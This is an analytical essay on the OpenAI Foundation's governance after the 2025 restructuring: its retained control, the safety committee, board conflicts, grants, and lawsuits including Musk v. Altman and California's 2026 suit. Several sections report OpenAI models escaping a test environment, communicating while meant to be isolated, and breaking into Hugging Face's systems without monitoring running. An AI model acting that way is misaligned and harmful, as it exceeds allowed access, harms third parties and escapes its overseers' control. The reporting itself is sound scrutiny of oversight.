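OpenAI's main defence is that the nonprofit now has a smaller share of a much bigger company. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) states that many potential investors turned down its recent funding rounds because they could not get ordinary shares. Its competitors did not have this problem. Musk's xAI had raised more than $12 billion, and Meta and Google planned to spend up to $65 billion and $75 billion respectively in 2025, much of it on AI. OpenAI's lawyers argued that if it fell behind, companies with no charitable mission would develop AGI instead.

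Obsolete points out that Bloomberg had earlier described one of those rounds as oversubscribed, meaning that investors offered more money than OpenAI wanted. Both reports could be true, since a round can fill even if some investors refuse to take part. But OpenAI raised $13 billion from Microsoft and then attracted SoftBank while the cap was still in place, so the cap didn't make fundraising impossible.

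The investors' conditions are better evidence, because they show how much money OpenAI could lose by keeping the cap. But OpenAI's board accepted money that the company might have to return unless it restructured, then told a regulator that the company had to restructure to keep the money. By May 2025 OpenAI did need to restructure, partly because its board had agreed to those conditions.

The defence also works only if the company's value grows a lot. Suppose OpenAI would have been worth $500 billion with the cap, and C was $255 billion. The nonprofit would have received $245 billion. For a 26% stake to be worth as much, OpenAI would have to be worth about $940 billion. Switching to ordinary shares would have to nearly double the company's value, which is possible if OpenAI would otherwise have run out of money for computers, but is a lot to expect from a change in the form of equity.

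The critics' argument is stronger for the case where OpenAI is extremely successful. The cap was meant to give the public most of the value if OpenAI transformed the economy, and the nonprofit now gets about a quarter of that value plus the warrant. Not For Private Gain concludes that the public loses from the exchange unless the shares and the warrant together are worth at least the expected value of the old rights. It could not check whether they are, because OpenAI had not disclosed the details of the caps or the economics of the warrant.

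I think the cap failed because the people who stood to lose money from it had more say than the people it was meant to benefit. It cost investors nothing in 2019, when profits large enough to reach it were a distant guess, but became expensive once such profits looked possible. Among those who stood to lose money by then, Microsoft had a veto, new investors had the right to reclaim their money, and employees could leave. Only the nonprofit's board and two attorneys general represented the intended beneficiaries. The board wanted the new funding, and the attorneys general obtained safeguards over control but did not save the cap.

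The exchange may also have made caution more expensive for the nonprofit. While OpenAI was far below the caps, the nonprofit's reported share of profits was 2%, so withholding a product cost it very little directly. It now bears 26% of any loss from withholding one. The difference is smaller than these percentages suggest, because delay under the old terms could also reduce the chance of ever passing the caps. Not For Private Gain raises a related concern that the warrant's deadline gives the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed.

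## Has the OpenAI Foundation used the control it kept?

OpenAI's nonprofit gave up its claim to all profits above the caps in October 2025 but kept control of the company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had insisted on the nonprofit keeping control, and they obtained about twenty written commitments to protect it. The company had a serious security failure nine months later, which provides some early evidence of how well the commitments work.

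### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI and the California Attorney General signed a memorandum of understanding on 27 October, the day before the recapitalization closed (California Attorney General, 2025). Delaware's attorney general then issued a statement of no objection on very similar terms (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025).

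The OpenAI Foundation's control comes from its Class N shares, a special class that gives it the sole power to appoint the directors of OpenAI Group, the for-profit company. The Foundation can also remove directors, but Not For Private Gain's *November update* points out that this power is not exclusive. If somebody else dismissed a director, the Foundation would still choose the replacement.

While the Foundation holds the Class N shares, OpenAI Group needs its written approval to:

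- change the company's mission or its corporate governance guidelines
- sell the company or a material part of its assets
- issue more Class N shares, or create other shares that vote on directors (with an exception for some Class B shares)
- change the charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder

These vetoes protect the Foundation's control but don't cover the company's ordinary business. OpenAI Group doesn't need the Foundation's approval to set its budget, sign a large contract or sell shares that carry no vote on directors. If the Foundation objects to such a decision for reasons unrelated to safety, its main remedy is to replace the company's directors.

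The Foundation's board can also give up the Class N shares. It must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control.

OpenAI Group must also give the Foundation free use of its research, models, other intellectual property and staff, as far as the Foundation reasonably needs them for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. This right is much broader than the research licence that the Howard Hughes Medical Institute keeps when it hands over an invention. However, the arrangements must preserve the property's value, so the Foundation presumably could not publish the weights of OpenAI's best model. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that the contract granting this right is not public and that little is known about what the company has provided.

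### When only the mission counts

On safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's charter requires directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests. Suppose a new model needs two more months of safety work and the delay would cost $1 billion. Directors of another public benefit corporation could weigh that loss against the danger, but OpenAI's directors must disregard the loss to shareholders.

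Directors could still take the money into account by arguing that it serves the mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. A director who wanted to release the model early could argue that the $1 billion would pay for safety research, or that a delay would help a less careful competitor. OpenAI's lawyers made similar arguments when they defended the end of the profit cap. Such an argument may be sincere, and sometimes it may be right, which makes the rule hard to apply against a director who uses it.

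It is also unclear which decisions the rule covers, because OpenAI has not said publicly how it interprets "safety and security". Not For Private Gain asks, for example, whether the Foundation's safety committee reviewed the company's February 2026 contract with the Pentagon.

That committee, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), has the Foundation's most important power. It can require safety measures, including halting a release, even when a model is within the company's own risk thresholds. OpenAI also agreed to sign a contract giving the SSC the right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair cannot be a director of OpenAI Group, but he can attend its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

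OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* describes the committee as already having the power to delay a release in 2024, before the restructuring. The California agreement made that power harder to remove quietly, because the Foundation must now tell the attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority.

### Two delayed models

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the SSC, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026. He said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". It had also delayed models many other times by asking for more information before its final review, he said, and nobody at the company had pushed back.

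This is the best public evidence that the Foundation's control has hurt OpenAI's business, since a late model earns nothing in the meantime and gives competitors time to catch up. But Kolter's testimony leaves out most of what we would need to judge the harm. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the transcript, says details are missing about when and why the committee used its powers. A three-day delay to finish some tests would do much less harm than a three-month delay in which a rival took OpenAI's customers. Either request could also date from before the restructuring.

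Managers may have accepted the committee's requests without pushback because they respect its judgement, or because the requests were too small a burden for anyone to mind. A long delay imposed over management's objections would be much stronger evidence that the mission binds the company, but there is no public example of one.

Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI as compliant on the committee's power to halt releases. It campaigned against the restructuring, so it has no obvious reason to flatter the company. The rating seems fair, since the committee has the power and has used it at least a little.

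### What the Hugging Face incident showed about oversight

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The incident happened while OpenAI was training and testing models, so there was no release for the SSC to stop. The SSC's authority also covers development, but its only known interventions concern releases.

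OpenAI's staff had several earlier chances to raise the alarm. Not For Private Gain's chronology, which draws on OpenAI's own reports and on press coverage, begins in May, when a team noticed that models that should have been isolated were communicating with one another. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to a test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The models crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI fixed it and resumed testing three days later. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had reported the attack publicly. OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitoring it uses to read models' reasoning was not running on these tests.

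Continuing the tests and restarting them were both safety and security decisions, and under the agreements only the mission should count in such decisions. The public doesn't know whether anyone told the SSC about the earlier warnings. If nobody did, its members could not have used their powers, but if they knew and let the tests continue, the problem was their judgement.

Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule, partly because of this incident. But the chronology doesn't show that anyone put money ahead of safety, and staff may have misjudged the danger. Models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests, although Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's case the most serious. So although the incident is fairly good evidence that OpenAI's structure didn't prevent the failure, it is weak evidence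 that the structure caused it.

OpenAI said afterwards that the SSC would oversee its investigation. In August the company paused a significant part of the work on its next model, Astra, until that work met stricter security requirements. The pause delayed work on an important product, which suggests that OpenAI will slow down after a serious incident. OpenAI presented the pause as the company's own decision, and it is unclear whether the committee asked for it.

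On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, dated from April 2025 and didn't set out safeguards for models at that level. OpenAI had planned to add them before a model reached it. Not For Private Gain complains that OpenAI was instead working out the safeguards as it went along, though it credits the company with promising an update.

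OpenAI released Astra within days. According to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, the SSC has the final say on releases, including Astra's, and Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents. So the committee presumably approved the release about six weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack. It may have had good reasons, such as better safeguards, but it has not explained them.

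The SSC could publish the number and length of the delays it requests, with a general reason for each, without revealing anything dangerous. The public would then have more evidence than two sentences of court testimony.

### Who does the overseeing?

The SSC's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mainly to run its grants and general operations, and still had no chief executive in September.

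The Foundation could easily fix a shortage of staff. It can require OpenAI Group to lend it people and technology for free, and if the company resisted, the Foundation's own board would decide. Borrowed staff would be checking their own employer's work, but the Foundation can also easily afford to hire its own. So if the committee lacks help, the board has probably not asked for it.

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the Musk case that the company "does AI research and ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". The question was about staff for safety research, so this may have been a reasonable answer, but it is an odd description of an organisation whose committee can stop the company's releases.

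In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four research organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. If their findings go directly to the SSC, its members will depend less on what managers choose to tell them.

### Nine people on both boards

The Foundation had eight directors when the restructuring closed, and seven of them also sat on OpenAI Group's board. By the autumn of 2026 it had eleven, and nine sat on both boards. The Foundation's strongest general power is to replace the company's directors, but most of its own directors would be voting on whether to replace themselves.

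OpenAI's *Our structure* says the overlap is meant to avoid "fragmented governance" and ensure that the mission and commercial success advance together. This reasoning has some merit, because directors who sit on the company's board should be much better informed than the 2023 board, two of whose members learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. But Kolter gets the same information as a non-voting observer. The other directors could also have been made observers, so that none of them would have had to supervise their own decisions.

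OpenAI's explanation also assumes that the mission and commercial success go together. They often will, since a useful product can benefit people and make money. When they don't, the same nine people have to think as directors of a business in one meeting and as directors of a charity in the next. To address this, the California agreement requires annual training on their duties, which the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide. Training can remind the directors of the conflict, but they still have to serve both organizations.

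Even the SSC is only partly separate from the company, because only its chair has to stay off the company's board. Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, who were on the committee in 2024, sit on the boards of both the Foundation and the company.

Many directors also have business ties to OpenAI or its market. Not For Private Gain counted six among the ten people who were on the Foundation's board in early September:

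| Director | Tie to OpenAI or its market |
|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Investments in OpenAI's partners and suppliers, including Helion Energy |
| Bret Taylor | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
| Adam D'Angelo | Runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | His firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres |
| David Vélez | Runs Nubank, an OpenAI customer |
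| Robin Vince | Runs BNY, an OpenAI customer |

All six also sit on OpenAI Group's nine-member board. The agreement requires a majority of the board to be independent, but the board itself decides whether a relationship could compromise a director's judgement. If it treated every tie in the table as disqualifying, only three of the nine directors would be independent, two short of a majority.

Treating every business tie to OpenAI as a conflict of interest would be too strict. A large bank that buys ChatGPT for its staff is a small part of OpenAI's business, and the bank's chief executive has little to gain personally from a reckless release. Investments in suppliers are more troubling, because their value can rise directly with OpenAI's spending. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which campaigners published a year after the agreement, says that OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip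 company Cerebras about two months after the restructuring, when Altman and D'Angelo both held Cerebras shares. It puts Altman's personal stakes in companies that deal with OpenAI at more than $2 billion.

Eldar and Ørberg propose barring anyone with a financial stake in the company from the nonprofit's board. That rule would probably not cover most of these ties, which are stakes in other companies through which a director can still gain from OpenAI's growth.

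### Does Paul Christiano's appointment meet the deadline?

California's agreement gave OpenAI a year to reduce the overlap. On 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano was joining its board and the SSC. He would also be a non-voting observer on the company's board.

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a widely used way of training models on people's judgements of the models' answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI in line with human interests. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

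In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at roughly 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and stressed that these were subjective estimates. He said developers should slow down where necessary, and that the world should judge them by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

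Whether Christiano satisfies the agreement depends on the meaning of "current". Under the agreement, "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director", besides the SSC's chair, will serve only on the nonprofit's board within a year. Christiano was not a director when OpenAI signed. If "current" means a director at that time, one of the existing directors had to leave the company's board, and none has. OpenAI's 2025 account supports this reading, since OpenAI said that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board.

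If "current" means a director at the end of the year, Christiano qualifies. Delaware's announcement also supports counting him, because it requires only that at least two Foundation directors, including the SSC's chair, not be on the company's board. Even the *OpenAI Report Card*, presumably a critical source, accepts that his appointment meets the requirement.

Moving an existing director would have made little practical difference, leaving eight of ten people on both boards instead of nine of eleven. Christiano's expertise probably helps the SSC more than that slight reduction in overlap would have. But he has one vote among eleven on the full board, so his influence will depend on the committee and on how much the others listen to him. His most effective power may be the ability to resign and explain why if they override him on something important, since that would embarrass a company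 that needs public trust.

### Did OpenAI drop safety from its mission?

The *OpenAI Report Card* also accuses OpenAI of removing safety from its mission during the restructuring. For several years, OpenAI's tax returns described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity". The 2024 return omits "safely" and uses a shorter description, ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The Foundation's website now uses the same words.

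But a tax return only summarises the mission. The nonprofit's legal purpose is in its certificate of incorporation, and under the California agreement that purpose stays as it was before the recapitalization. Delaware's attorney general describes it as including the "safe development and distribution" of AGI. The OpenAI Charter has used the shorter wording since 2018. Not For Private Gain, which assesses OpenAI strictly, found no public change to the mission since the restructuring and rates OpenAI as compliant.

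OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from a summary of its mission, but its legal mission did not change. The wording could still matter a little, because when directors must consider only the mission, a mention of safety in the widely quoted summary would help the cautious ones.

OpenAI must also keep publishing the Charter. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first. Keeping that promise could cost the company most of its value. The Charter is still on OpenAI's website, but the company has given little indication of how it would decide when the promise applies.

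An annual report would be a good place to explain this. The agreement requires OpenAI Group to publish a report demonstrating its progress towards the mission at least once a year, so the first was due around late October 2026. Not For Private Gain found none by early September, and there was no news of one by early December. OpenAI may have published it with little publicity, or may take "annually" to mean by the end of the calendar year. If the report is late, OpenAI has missed one of the easiest commitments to keep.

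### A very rich charity with few grants so far

The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million. By the end of the year it held $140.2 billion of shares in OpenAI Group and rights to another $26.8 billion, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes a New York Times report on the Foundation's tax filing. The rights are presumably the warrant it received in the recapitalization. The shares and rights made it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets.

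The Foundation awarded about $41 million in grants that year, to more than 200 organisations. That is about 0.025% of its $167 billion in assets, but the comparison is unfair because it had owned the shares for only two months. Its plan for the following year, announced in March 2026, was to spend at least $1 billion, which is still only 0.6% of those assets. A private foundation of the same size would have to pay out more than $8 billion a year, but the Foundation is a public charity and has no such obligation.

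When OpenAI restructured, the Foundation also committed $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", as Transformer reported. Spending it at $1 billion a year would take 25 years. Not For Private Gain calls the pace surprising, because Altman said in August that he expected OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If he is right, money that arrives in the 2040s will be too late to help people prepare.

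The Foundation has good reasons to start slowly. A new organisation that tried to give away $8 billion in its first year would probably waste a lot of it. The Foundation's wealth is also almost entirely in one private company's shares, which it would have to sell or borrow against. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute had a similar problem before it sold Hughes Aircraft. But the OpenAI Foundation can sell ordinary shares and keep its Class N shares, so it can spend far more without losing its power to appoint directors.

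The Foundation's grants fall under three programmes: life sciences, AI resilience, and civil society and philanthropy. Not For Private Gain says these areas suit the mission and praises some of the people hired to run them, but warns that charitable money may pay for things the company would otherwise have bought. In June 2026 the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI, while Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to contribute from their ordinary corporate funds. The work may well be worthwhile, but if OpenAI Group would have paid for it anyway, the Foundation's contribution has only saved investors money.

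New investment has meanwhile reduced the Foundation's percentage stake. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment in February, at a valuation of $730 billion before the money came in. The round eventually reached $122 billion, which made the company worth $852 billion. If all of that money bought new shares, the Foundation's stake became

26% × 730 / 852 ≈ 22.3%

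This smaller stake was worth about $190 billion, up from $130 billion at the recapitalization. The Class N shares give the Foundation the same control as before. If it now blocked a release at a cost of $1 billion to the company, it would bear about $223 million of the loss, compared with $260 million under its earlier, larger stake. The other shareholders would bear more, and may resist such a decision.

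### OpenAI's plans to list its shares

Those people may soon include the general public. Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026) reports that OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork in June 2026 that would allow it to sell shares on a stock exchange. In August its chief financial officer told employees that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner. Altman has since decided against listing in 2026.

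A listing would help the Foundation in some ways. The Foundation could sell shares whenever it needed money for grants, and it would no longer rely on occasional funding rounds to learn what its holdings were worth. OpenAI would also have to publish much more about itself, including large transactions with companies in which its directors have an interest, so outsiders would depend less on court cases and campaigners for that information.

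However, if the company's shares were publicly traded and the SSC halted a major release, the share price might fall within minutes, and employees and pension funds would know how much they had lost. The directors who also sit on the company's board would hear from those shareholders the same day. These directors are not allowed to consider shareholders' losses in a safety decision, but they would find the losses much harder to ignore.

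The listing itself doesn't have to weaken the Foundation's legal control, because OpenAI can sell ordinary shares to the public and leave the Class N shares with the Foundation. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that it will do this and that the SSC's contractual rights will survive. Investors might pay more for a company that no charity could overrule, so the Foundation may come under pressure to give up some of its powers before the sale. Under the agreement, OpenAI Group can't take away the Class N rights without the Foundation's written approval, but nine of the eleven people who would decide whether to approve are on OpenAI Group's board.

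## Who can enforce the mission if the board does not?

If the OpenAI Foundation's directors voted to give up the shares that let them control OpenAI, very few people could ask a court to stop them. Anyone who sues needs standing, a legally recognised stake in the dispute. Shareholders in an ordinary company have standing because they lose money when directors misbehave. A charity has no shareholders, and the group it exists to help may be as broad as hospital patients or, in OpenAI's case, all of humanity. Courts rarely let members of such a group sue, partly because the charity could have to spend its money on lawyers.

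### Who has standing, and for how long

California's nonprofit law limits who can sue over a breach of charitable trust, meaning the misuse of property that a charity holds for its purpose. Those who can sue are the charity itself, its officers, directors and members (many charities have no members), anyone with a contractual or property interest in the assets, and the attorney general. Anyone else can ask the attorney general for permission to sue on the state's behalf, but the attorney general can refuse.

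In California, a single director can sue the rest of the board. In *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that a director who loses her seat after filing such a suit can continue it, so a board can't end the case by voting her out. But she has to file while she is still a director, and the directors who left OpenAI's board in November 2023 had not done so. OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware, so a court might apply Delaware's rules instead.

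Donors traditionally have no say over a gift once they have made it, unless they kept a right to enforce its terms. In 2001 a New York appeals court made an exception and let the widow of Brinkley Smithers, acting for his estate, sue a hospital over the $10 million he had given for an alcoholism treatment centre. Other courts have been less willing to allow such suits, so a donor who wants to enforce a condition should reserve the right to do so in the gift agreement.

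Shareholders of OpenAI Group can sue to enforce its public benefit, but only if they own at least 2% of the shares, worth about $17 billion at the company's valuation of $852 billion. If OpenAI lists its shares, $2 million worth will be enough, so a charity or a wealthy critic could buy enough to sue. The suit would probably fail, though, because the law requires so little of the directors.

Time limits further restrict who can sue. In California, a private person typically has three or four years to bring a claim like this, from when they discovered the problem or should have, while the attorney general generally has ten years to sue over charitable property. The shorter limit is a particular problem when a mission erodes gradually, because no single step may seem worth a lawsuit, and by the time the overall change is obvious, it may be too late to challenge the most important step.

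### Why attorneys general tend to settle

The attorney general is usually the only outsider with both the right and the time to sue, but may not have the staff. *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector* (Lott, Boris and colleagues, 2016) counted about 355 full-time equivalent staff in the state offices that oversee charities. The United States has more than a million charities, and nearly a third of the offices had less than one full-time employee to oversee them.

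A state attorney general has good reasons to negotiate with a rich charity rather than sue it. A lawsuit can take years and occupy much of the office's staff, and a loss would encourage other charities to resist. A settlement secures some protection immediately. The charity also wants to settle, because uncertainty can hold up a sale or a funding round. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, for example, obtained written commitments from OpenAI without going to court.

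Outsiders see little of the bargaining when a state attorney general settles a case, so they can't tell whether the official got everything a court would have ordered or gave up a strong claim to avoid a long case. Most state attorneys general are also elected, which gives them their own reasons to prefer some cases to others.

### The sale of .org

An intervention can take as little as a letter, as it did in the proposed sale of the .org registry. In November 2019 the Internet Society, a nonprofit that supports the development of the internet, agreed to sell the organisation that runs the .org domain to Ethos Capital, a private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. More than ten million web addresses end in .org, many of them belonging to charities. The sale would have turned the registry into a for-profit company with $360 million of debt.

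The Internet Society wanted to sell the registry for reasons similar to those of the medical charities that sold their assets. It relied on the registry for most of its income and wanted an endowment instead. But charities that used .org feared higher prices, because the limit on price increases had ended a few months earlier. Ethos offered to keep increases to an average of 10% a year for eight years, which would still have let the wholesale price of an address rise from about $10 to about $21.

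The sale needed the consent of ICANN, the California nonprofit that coordinates the internet's naming system. Xavier Becerra, then California's attorney general, had no direct authority over the Internet Society's decision to sell, but he supervised ICANN as a charity. In April 2020 he wrote to ICANN urging it to refuse and said his office would take whatever action was necessary. About two weeks later ICANN refused, citing the debt and the change from a nonprofit to a for-profit owner.

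ICANN might have rejected the sale even without the letter, since it had already delayed its decision several times and received many objections. But the letter probably made approval look much riskier. ICANN also had little to lose by complying, because the Internet Society was the one giving up $1.135 billion. The registry and its yearly income stayed with the Internet Society, a nonprofit whose own board had wanted to sell.

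### The Hershey Trust

Pennsylvania's attorney general stopped a much larger sale in 2002, with worse results for the charity. The Hershey Trust, which supports a school for children from poor families, held about 31% of The Hershey Company's shares and 77% of the votes, and more than half of its wealth was in the company. News broke in July that the trustees planned to sell, and Wrigley, the chewing gum company, eventually offered about $12.5 billion for the whole business.

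People in the town of Hershey feared for their jobs. Attorney General Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, asked a court to block the sale because it could harm the community. The court issued a preliminary injunction in September. The divided trustees abandoned the sale later that month.

The legal scholars Klick and Sitkoff (2008) estimated the cost in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*. They used an event study, which compares a share's actual return with the return that movements in the wider market would predict:

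abnormal return = actual return − predicted return

Hershey's shares rose from $62.50 to $78.30 on news of the planned sale, an abnormal return of more than 25%. When the trustees cancelled the sale, the shares fell to $65, an abnormal return of nearly −12%. Klick and Sitkoff concluded that blocking the sale had destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth. The trust's share of that loss was 31%, or roughly $850 million. The trust also remained heavily dependent on one company.

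Klick and Sitkoff argue that the intervention harmed the charity, because the money would have helped needy children. This is hard to dispute if the trust is judged by its stated purpose, which was to run a school. The attorney general made it give up money to protect employees and a town. The large rise in Hershey's shares since 2002 doesn't refute the argument, because a diversified fund would have grown too.

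The estimate leaves out any losses to the town. If a buyer had paid a high price partly because it expected to close factories, some of the shareholders' gain would have come from the workers' losses. Soon afterwards, Pennsylvania's legislature passed a law that made it harder for trustees to sell control of such a company without considering the community.

The Hershey case should worry anyone who expects an attorney general to protect a safety mission. During an election campaign, Fisher used his power over a charity for a purpose that wasn't the charity's own. Another official could press OpenAI to keep jobs in California or release a popular product sooner, and describe that as protecting the public. But Fisher's argument that the state may consider harm to people outside the charity could also support an official trying to stop a dangerous model.

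### Health insurers that became companies

In the 1990s, California regulators faced nonprofit health insurers that wanted to become for-profit companies. In some earlier conversions of California health plans, managers had bought the business at prices that soon looked far too low. Critics argued that a nonprofit insurer's full value should stay in charitable use because tax exemptions had helped build the business.

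The largest case was Blue Cross of California. It moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, and in 1993 sold about a fifth of WellPoint's shares to the public. Blue Cross said it owed no special payment to charity because it was still a nonprofit and owned the rest of the shares. The state's Department of Corporations, which regulated health plans, disagreed, and legislators and the campaign group Consumers Union also pressed Blue Cross to pay. When the insurer converted fully in 1996, roughly $3 billion in cash and shares went to two new foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation.

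Regulators got a very good price, and the foundations still fund health programmes in California. But Blue Cross's policyholders no longer had a nonprofit insurer. If its mission had been to charge sick people less than a commercial insurer would, a grant-making foundation was only a partial substitute.

OpenAI similarly moved its work into a subsidiary and later had to negotiate how much the nonprofit should receive. California's attorney general went further than the insurance regulators by insisting that the nonprofit keep control as well as shares.

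The property in these cases was a contract to run .org, shares in a chocolate company and a set of insurance businesses, not patents or software. An official could look up Hershey's share price or commission a valuation of WellPoint. Intellectual property can be much harder to value, particularly an unreleased AI model. An attorney general who watches only for sales could also miss an exclusive licence that gives away most of the property's value.

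### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk's lawsuit was the most prominent attempt by a private person to enforce OpenAI's mission. He sued in federal court on 5 August 2024. His main claims were that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had breached a charitable trust by using the $38 million he gave the nonprofit to build a for-profit business, and that they had unjustly enriched themselves by doing so. AP reports that Brockman put his own stake in OpenAI at about $30 billion. Musk also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach of trust.

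*Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Musk sought $150 billion and a court order undoing OpenAI's for-profit structure. He asked for the money to go to charity and also wanted Altman off the board. California's attorney general declined to join the case in 2025. Musk had started a competitor, xAI, and OpenAI's lawyers presented the suit as an attempt to damage a rival, but his motives don't settle whether he was right.

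Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told the jury, "You can't steal a charity." He compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Molo also questioned Brockman about an early journal entry that said starting a for-profit and cutting Musk out would be "morally bankrupt". Altman and Brockman replied that Musk had demanded control and stopped funding OpenAI when they refused. OpenAI also denied promising to remain a nonprofit forever.

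The jury never decided between these accounts, because the first question on the verdict form was whether Musk had sued in time. The charitable trust claim had a three-year limit, so the cutoff was 5 August 2021. OpenAI argued that the claims arose before then. Musk's direct donations had ended in 2017, and OpenAI had created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Musk argued that the breach was not complete, or at least that he didn't know about it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment, which he said removed the profit caps.

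His choice of date had some weaknesses, because OpenAI had announced the capped-profit company publicly in 2019 and formally kept the caps until October 2025. But the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had twice refused before trial to dismiss the case as late, because the two sides disagreed about the facts.

On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it the same day and dismissed the claims, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding" (Michigan Public, 2026). The claim against Microsoft failed too. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* notes that the jurors never considered OpenAI's argument that Musk had acted unfairly by trying to hire away its staff.

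Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. The verdict does suggest that the jurors thought Musk knew, or should have known, enough to sue before August 2021, which weakens his claim that OpenAI hid its plans from him. But OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, overstated the result when he called the verdict "substantive" and said the jury had found Musk's stories to be "stories, not facts".

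Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk loses his $134 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact. Even if Musk won the appeal on timing, he would probably get another trial rather than a ruling that OpenAI had broken its promises.

The lawsuit still gave the public more information about OpenAI's nonprofit than any regulator had. Witnesses had to testify under oath, and outsiders know only because of this case that the Foundation's safety committee has delayed models. But few private critics could pay for a case like this, and someone who can afford to sue an $852 billion company may well be a competitor.

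### California goes to court

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of OpenAI in September 2026, after the company's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing. He served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group as defendants.

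The complaint alleges that hundreds of AI agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. It blames a culture at OpenAI that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

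Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, reports that OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general. In the complaint, however, the attorney general alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents. No court has yet tested these allegations. If they are true, even an office with legal power to demand documents struggled to find out what had happened.

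The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not on charity law or the 2025 agreement. Bonta therefore doesn't have to show that the Foundation's directors betrayed its mission. He can argue that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards and that its tests endangered the public. Those claims are probably easier to prove than a breach of the directors' duties, since courts usually defer to directors' good-faith decisions. But he could bring the same claims against a company with no charitable mission.

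The penalties may be small. The law allows $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents once against both defendants, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

A court could instead count one violation for each person it finds OpenAI misled. At $2,500 each, a million violations by one defendant would bring a penalty of $2.5 billion. Any penalty against the Foundation would come out of charitable funds. The suit's other demands matter more for safety, because the state wants binding orders that would make OpenAI stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from those practices.

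### Other official investigations

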